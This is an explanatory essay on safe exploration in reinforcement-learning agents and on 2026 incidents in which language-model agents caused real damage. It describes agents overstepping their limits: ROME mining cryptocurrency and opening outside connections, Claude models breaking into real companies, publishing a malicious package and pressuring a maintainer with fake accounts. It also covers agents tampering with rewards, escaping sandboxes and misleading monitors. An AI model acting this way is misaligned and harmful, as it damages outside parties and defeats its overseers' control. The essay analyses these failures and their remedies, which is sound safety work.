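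The agent also can't be run in any realistic setting, because it would have to weigh an enormous number of models and plan against the worst of them. Cohen suggested an approximation in which an adversary looks for a simple model that fits past observations but makes the agent's plan look bad. This resembles the ensembles used in offline learning, but it actively searches for a model instead of training a few networks from different starting points. Cohen also warned that such shortcuts might invalidate the safety results. If the search misses the doctored model, nothing stops the agent from causing the event.

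A shorter list of models makes the calculation easier but is more likely to leave out the true world. Cohen and Hutter can include every computable world, so assuming that the list contains the true one is almost harmless, but the calculation is then impossible in practice. Kosoy's finite list is manageable only if it is short. If a designer writes ten hypotheses about a warehouse, all with dry floors, every one of them may imply that the advisor would drive at full speed. The agent would then pass its own safety check on the first wet day and crash.

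### Asking in unfamiliar situations

In a 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues describe an agent that asks its mentor for help when its situation differs too much from those in which it has already seen the mentor act. The agent doesn't use a list of possible worlds.

In their model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent aims to maximise the product of these probabilities over all T steps. The objective is a product because small risks add up over time, as they also do for an agent restricted by a shield. The agent sees only the mentor's choices, never these probabilities.

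The main assumption is "local generalisation". If the mentor would take a certain action in situation x′, then taking it in a similar situation x adds a risk of at most

L × distance between x and x′

compared with what the mentor would do in x. With L = 0.1 and a distance of 0.02, the extra risk is at most 0.002.

This is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any agent that asks the mentor on only a vanishing share of steps becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would. For example, the possible situations might form a line of length 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections, each with its own independently chosen safe action. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million steps can learn the safe action for at most a tenth of the sections. In the rest it must guess, and it is wrong about half the time. With L = 1, each wrong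 action adds an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the million steps is about 1 in 77,000.

The positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. (Formally, the class must have finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension if the situations aren't too concentrated.) The agent keeps a weight for each policy in an approximation of this class and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor's answers. At each step, it draws a policy according to the weights. If the mentor has already taken that policy's action in a similar enough situation, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random to keep learning.

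An agent makes few mistakes if it learns the mentor's policy, and those mistakes stay small if it asks the mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. Plaut and colleagues proved that such an agent's total extra chance of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, tends to zero as the planned number of steps grows, as does the share of steps on which it asks for help. They ended the paper by asking whether an agent could also earn high rewards in environments with irreversible actions and no resets.

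### Irreversible environments

In 2025, Plaut and colleagues answered yes, under similar assumptions. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state but then follows a separate path. If the mentor goes to "heaven" and the agent to "hell", the agent's regret includes all the reward it loses afterwards. This makes the standard stricter than the long-run comparisons used for Mentee and the pessimistic agent.

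The researchers prove that any agent that reliably avoids catastrophe in the earlier model also earns nearly as much as the mentor here. Part of the agent's regret comes from reaching worse states than the mentor, and the rest comes from choosing worse actions in the states it does reach. For the first part, the researchers treat any drift from the states the mentor would have reached as the catastrophe to avoid. This works because the algorithm never observes the risks, so the same behaviour is safe for every definition of risk that satisfies local generalisation.

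The agent's regret and the number of times it asks both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives the following shares of a million steps:

| Dimensions | Share of steps on which the agent asks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 3 | 18% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 93% |

With 100 dimensions, the agent asks for help almost as often after a million steps as one that always asks, because covering a space with many dimensions takes so many examples. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting from stored data could reduce the number of questions.

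The agent in the 2025 paper matches the mentor, while Kosoy's can approach the best possible reward even with a mediocre advisor. But Kosoy's bound applies only to a finite number of states and hypotheses. The 2025 result allows infinitely many states, and it requires a class of policies that contains the mentor's rather than a list of possible worlds.

### Can the agent tell what is unfamiliar?

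The 2025 algorithm assumes that the agent can measure perfectly how similar two situations are. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut reports tests of asking for help in CoinRun, a video game where similarity proved difficult to measure. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies as skilfully as before, but ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand wall. This is misdirected exploitation, because the agent had learned the wrong goal and pursued it competently.

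The researchers then let the agent hand over control to a mentor for the rest of a level. Some established methods for detecting unfamiliar situations, including disagreement among several networks, did no better than asking for help at random at the start of a level. With one of the two best methods, the agent asked when its most likely action had a low probability. With the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step, so it was more likely to get help the longer it had gone without finding the coin. Plaut calls the success of all the methods moderate at best, and notes that asking at random at every step works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun.

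A detector that looks for strange images can easily miss the moved coin, because the image changes only slightly even though the agent should now act very differently.

A person may also answer too late, so Plaut wants agents to do nothing or follow a safe fallback policy while they wait. This helps a robot at a workbench more than a car on a motorway. Plaut accepts that one person can supervise only so many agents, but argues that where the stakes are high, we should deploy only agents that we can supervise at least partly.

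### Does the mentor have to know what is safe?

A supervisor who blocks actions has to recognise danger in whatever the agent proposes, including plans no person would have thought of, while a mentor who acts in the agent's place only has to act safely. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may be unable to recognise that a complicated sequence of actions leads to disaster, yet be very unlikely to carry it out themselves. Similarly, a chemist who follows a standard recipe can work safely without knowing which other mixtures would explode.

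This is a good argument for agents that ask, but it applies best in situations the mentor already knows how to handle. An agent that shares control may reach a state the mentor would never have reached alone. Someone who always drives at moderate speed may have no safe habits for taking over a car at 200 kilometres an hour. Kosoy's conditions exclude this problem by requiring the advisor to be safe in every state. Cohen and Hutter's theorem doesn't rule it out, because the theorem limits what the agent does for the first time but not what the mentor does.

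Asking doesn't help if nobody has the relevant knowledge, even as a habit. An advisor who can't tell the mirrored worlds apart would have to guess, like the agent. Plaut and colleagues likewise guarantee only that their agent is nearly as safe as its mentor. They suggest that it may be better not to use such an agent where no mentor is almost always safe.

### Corrupted rewards as traps

A mentor can also help when the reward is wrong. Kosoy has suggested treating corrupted rewards as a kind of trap. In a corrupt state, the agent's reward no longer reflects what people want, for example because the agent has tampered with the device that measures it. The false reward may be so high that the agent never has a reason to leave. If the mentor never enters such states, an agent that takes only actions the mentor might take will stay out of them too.

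An advisor who knows that setting B on the three-setting machine ruins material never picks it. As long as the agent keeps the correct hypothesis about the advisor, B fails the safety check, however good the meter readings are. But Kosoy's 2019 regret bound doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the same known reward function for every hypothesis. B is the best setting under that function, so an advisor who never picks it violates the condition about taking one of the best actions.

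The pessimistic agent can consider several hypotheses about the reward. Cohen and Hutter imagine an operator who enters rewards on a keyboard. One model predicts that the reward depends on how satisfied the operator is, and another that it depends only on which keys someone presses. An ordinary Bayesian agent has a reason to test the second model by seizing the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that keeps both among its top models assumes the worst case, in which seizing the keyboard earns little reward because it displeases the operator. Cohen thinks this protection needs a much lower β than the theorem about unprecedented events does, but the argument is informal.

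## Language-model agents on real computer systems

A language-model agent that can run programs can do damage while it learns, much as a robot can. Developers train and test such agents in isolated computing environments called sandboxes, and usually start each task in a fresh one. This undoes any damage inside the sandbox, but not damage to other people's computers. The Decoder reports that METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, in some cases by escaping from sandboxes.

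### ROME mines cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025), by a team linked to Alibaba, describes the training of a coding agent called ROME. In each episode, the agent worked on a task in a sandbox over many turns and then received a reward.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from servers that were training a language-model agent. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a faulty network setting or an intruder, but the violations kept recurring at irregular intervals, and their times matched episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had used the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency, and in one case had opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let someone bypass the firewall. It had not been told to do any of this, and its tasks did not require it.

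The team called these actions "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning and concluded that current models are markedly underdeveloped in safety and controllability. It then built training tasks with hidden hazards, such as a code-editing task in which the agent could take a shortcut by changing protected system files. For each task, the team produced an example solution that avoids the hazard, for use in later training.

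### Rare accident or reinforced habit?

The word "instrumental" suggests that the mining served one of the agent's purposes, but the team's account doesn't identify one. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a forum post, warns that a bad action alone doesn't establish misalignment, and says that researchers who investigated worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations.

The mining may have been a by-product of exploration. A language model samples each word from its policy's probabilities, and reinforcement learning relies on this variety to find better solutions. ROME trained on more than a million recorded episodes. If its starting policy had a 1 in 100,000 chance of mining in any episode, about ten episodes in a million would include mining, even if training had never encouraged it.

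Alternatively, training may have reinforced the behaviour, perhaps because extra access or computing power had helped the agent with earlier tasks. That would be misdirected exploitation. The paper warns that faulty tests can reward flawed work and teach an agent to exploit the tests.

Records of how often the behaviour occurred at each stage of training, including before reinforcement learning began, would help to decide between these readings. A steadily rising rate would suggest reinforcement, while a constant low rate would suggest chance. It would also help to compare the reward earned in episodes with the behaviour to the reward earned in other episodes on the same tasks.

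Suppose 40% of all episodes pass their tests and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. Suppose also that training makes the actions in an episode more likely if its reward is above the average of 0.4 and less likely if it is below:

| Pass rate of episodes with mining | Average reward above or below 0.4 | Likely effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.1 | Mining becomes rarer |
| 40% | 0 | No consistent effect |
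| 50% | +0.1 | Mining becomes more common |

The team's account of the incident includes neither record. The team reported that the violations had "no clear temporal pattern", which is slightly more consistent with chance than with steady reinforcement. This is weak evidence, though, because a count of firewall alerts doesn't show the rate of violations per episode.

Even if the mining happened by chance, it may not count as exploration. Under the value-of-information test, applied to the developers as it was for ε-greedy agents, it counts only if they would have removed the randomness once there was nothing left to learn. Developers often keep some randomness in a finished language model to vary its answers. If the finished ROME still mined occasionally at the settings its users get, the harm would not come from exploration. Running the finished policy many times in a sealed sandbox could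 show whether it does.

### Claude attacks real companies

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched the records of about 141,000 of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident.

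All four began as "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of data. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open:

- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. It downloaded user data and altered records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
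- An internal research model lost its target when the target machine shut down, and broke into an unrelated system nearby.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own task impossible and tried eight times to give up, but a fault in the test software prevented it. It also broke into an outside system.

The exercise called for breaking into systems, so whether a break-in was acceptable depended on whose system it was. Suppose a model assigns a successful break-in a value of +1 if the target belongs to the exercise and −100 if it is real. If the model estimates a 0.1% chance that the target is real, the attack's expected value is about 0.9. At 5%, it is about −4. The expected value is positive only if the estimated chance is below about 1%.

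Anthropic replayed part of the Mythos 5 incident and asked the model how likely its target was to be real. The model answered 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less instead of stopping.

The attacks were misdirected exploitation, because the models were trying to complete the task but misunderstood their situation. The models were also exploring in a narrower sense, which Hubinger called exploration within an episode. Much of their work was searching unfamiliar systems for passwords or the flag, and they would have had no reason to search if they couldn't use what they found. For an agent that carries out long plans, it therefore makes more sense to apply the test to the whole plan than to each step. The plan to break in and search looked best because the model thought the target was part of the exercise, and it would have looked just as good if this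 had been the model's last task.

### Why a mistake was not the whole explanation

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because it thought the models had "arguably reasonably" believed that the real systems were simulated. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models had said. It now identified two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, which favours whatever evidence justifies carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

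Mythos 5 could recognise the signs it had ignored, which was part of the evidence for bias. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident without the earlier context, the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described the evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. This comparison somewhat overstates the bias, because the missing context included a false statement that there was no internet access. Even an unbiased reader who trusted that statement would have discounted some of the signs.

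A second experiment is more convincing. The researchers edited the records of the incidents to give the models better information, then let them continue from that point many times:

| Model | Information added | Share of reruns that still acted against outside systems |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the systems were real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
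| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the system forbidding access | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note in the instructions forbidding access | 0% |

A false belief was apparently not the only problem. When there were signs that the systems were real, Mythos 5 said its target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only the plain statement stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of reruns.

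Opus 4.7 was already correct that the company was real, but it was mistaken about having permission, which is a mistake about what people want. In follow-up questions, it answered 75% of the time that it was authorised, but when the researchers asked who had authorised it, it always answered that nobody had.

The internal research model did stop after recognising that its target was a real company, which Anthropic had taken as an encouraging sign in July. But when the researchers reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. When they inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that the target was real, it backed off every time.

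A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also suggests that better information isn't enough. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. In the most severe case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues rebuilt the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

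Mythos 5 seems to take harmful actions unusually often. In a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Anthropic found that it took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so it is unclear how often they would take such actions on a real system.

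### What each remedy changes

Isolation limits the damage an agent can do regardless of why it acts, so it works equally well against a random action during training and a deliberate attack based on a false belief. AISI (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm from models "regardless of whether they behave as expected". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to block all connections by default except the one to the model itself, and to check this before every test.

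Isolation can still fail. The software that ran ROME's sandboxes could restrict network access, yet the traffic got out, and OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown flaw. Developers therefore also need to monitor what their agents do. Ciaran Martin, founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the 2026 incidents had a lack of monitoring in common and that developers should not test without it.

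An agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic ran an existing language-model monitor on the records of the incidents. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because references to a simulation in the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify them as harmless. When the researchers hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. But the same monitor caught the internal research model only because that model's reasoning described the harm, so hiding the reasoning is not always safer. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block an action before it takes effect, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

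Training changes the policy itself. The example solutions for ROME are meant to make safe actions more likely. Anthropic similarly makes some training tasks impossible and rewards the model only for accepting failure. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, while a version trained on more of these tasks averaged about 2.8. Anthropic had left early versions of the tasks out of the final model's training, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. It now regards leaving them out as a mistake.

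Bad training tasks can have the opposite effect. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that were open to reward hacking. In a simulation based on the OpenAI incident, that model attacked Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the company's ordinary models did so. This doesn't prove that faulty tasks caused the real incidents. Anthropic also had the kind of record that is missing for ROME. Mild biased reasoning fell from 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on to 2.0% later, so training didn't seem to be reinforcing the habit. The company found no definite cause.

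Penalizing the agent may lead it to learn to evade the monitor, as METR warned. Anthropic says it modified the monitor it uses in training to avoid encouraging this.

Accurate information corrects an agent's false beliefs about its situation. Anthropic now recommends telling an agent "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If somebody misconfigures the sandbox, the instruction still applies, but the statement becomes false and may lead the agent to treat a real website as a simulated one. Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that each task can be solved, since agents with an impossible task often look for a solution outside the exercise. When Anthropic reran the research model's incident and gave the model permission to abandon a broken task without penalty, the model always did so within four turns of finding its target gone.

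A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the model's next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.
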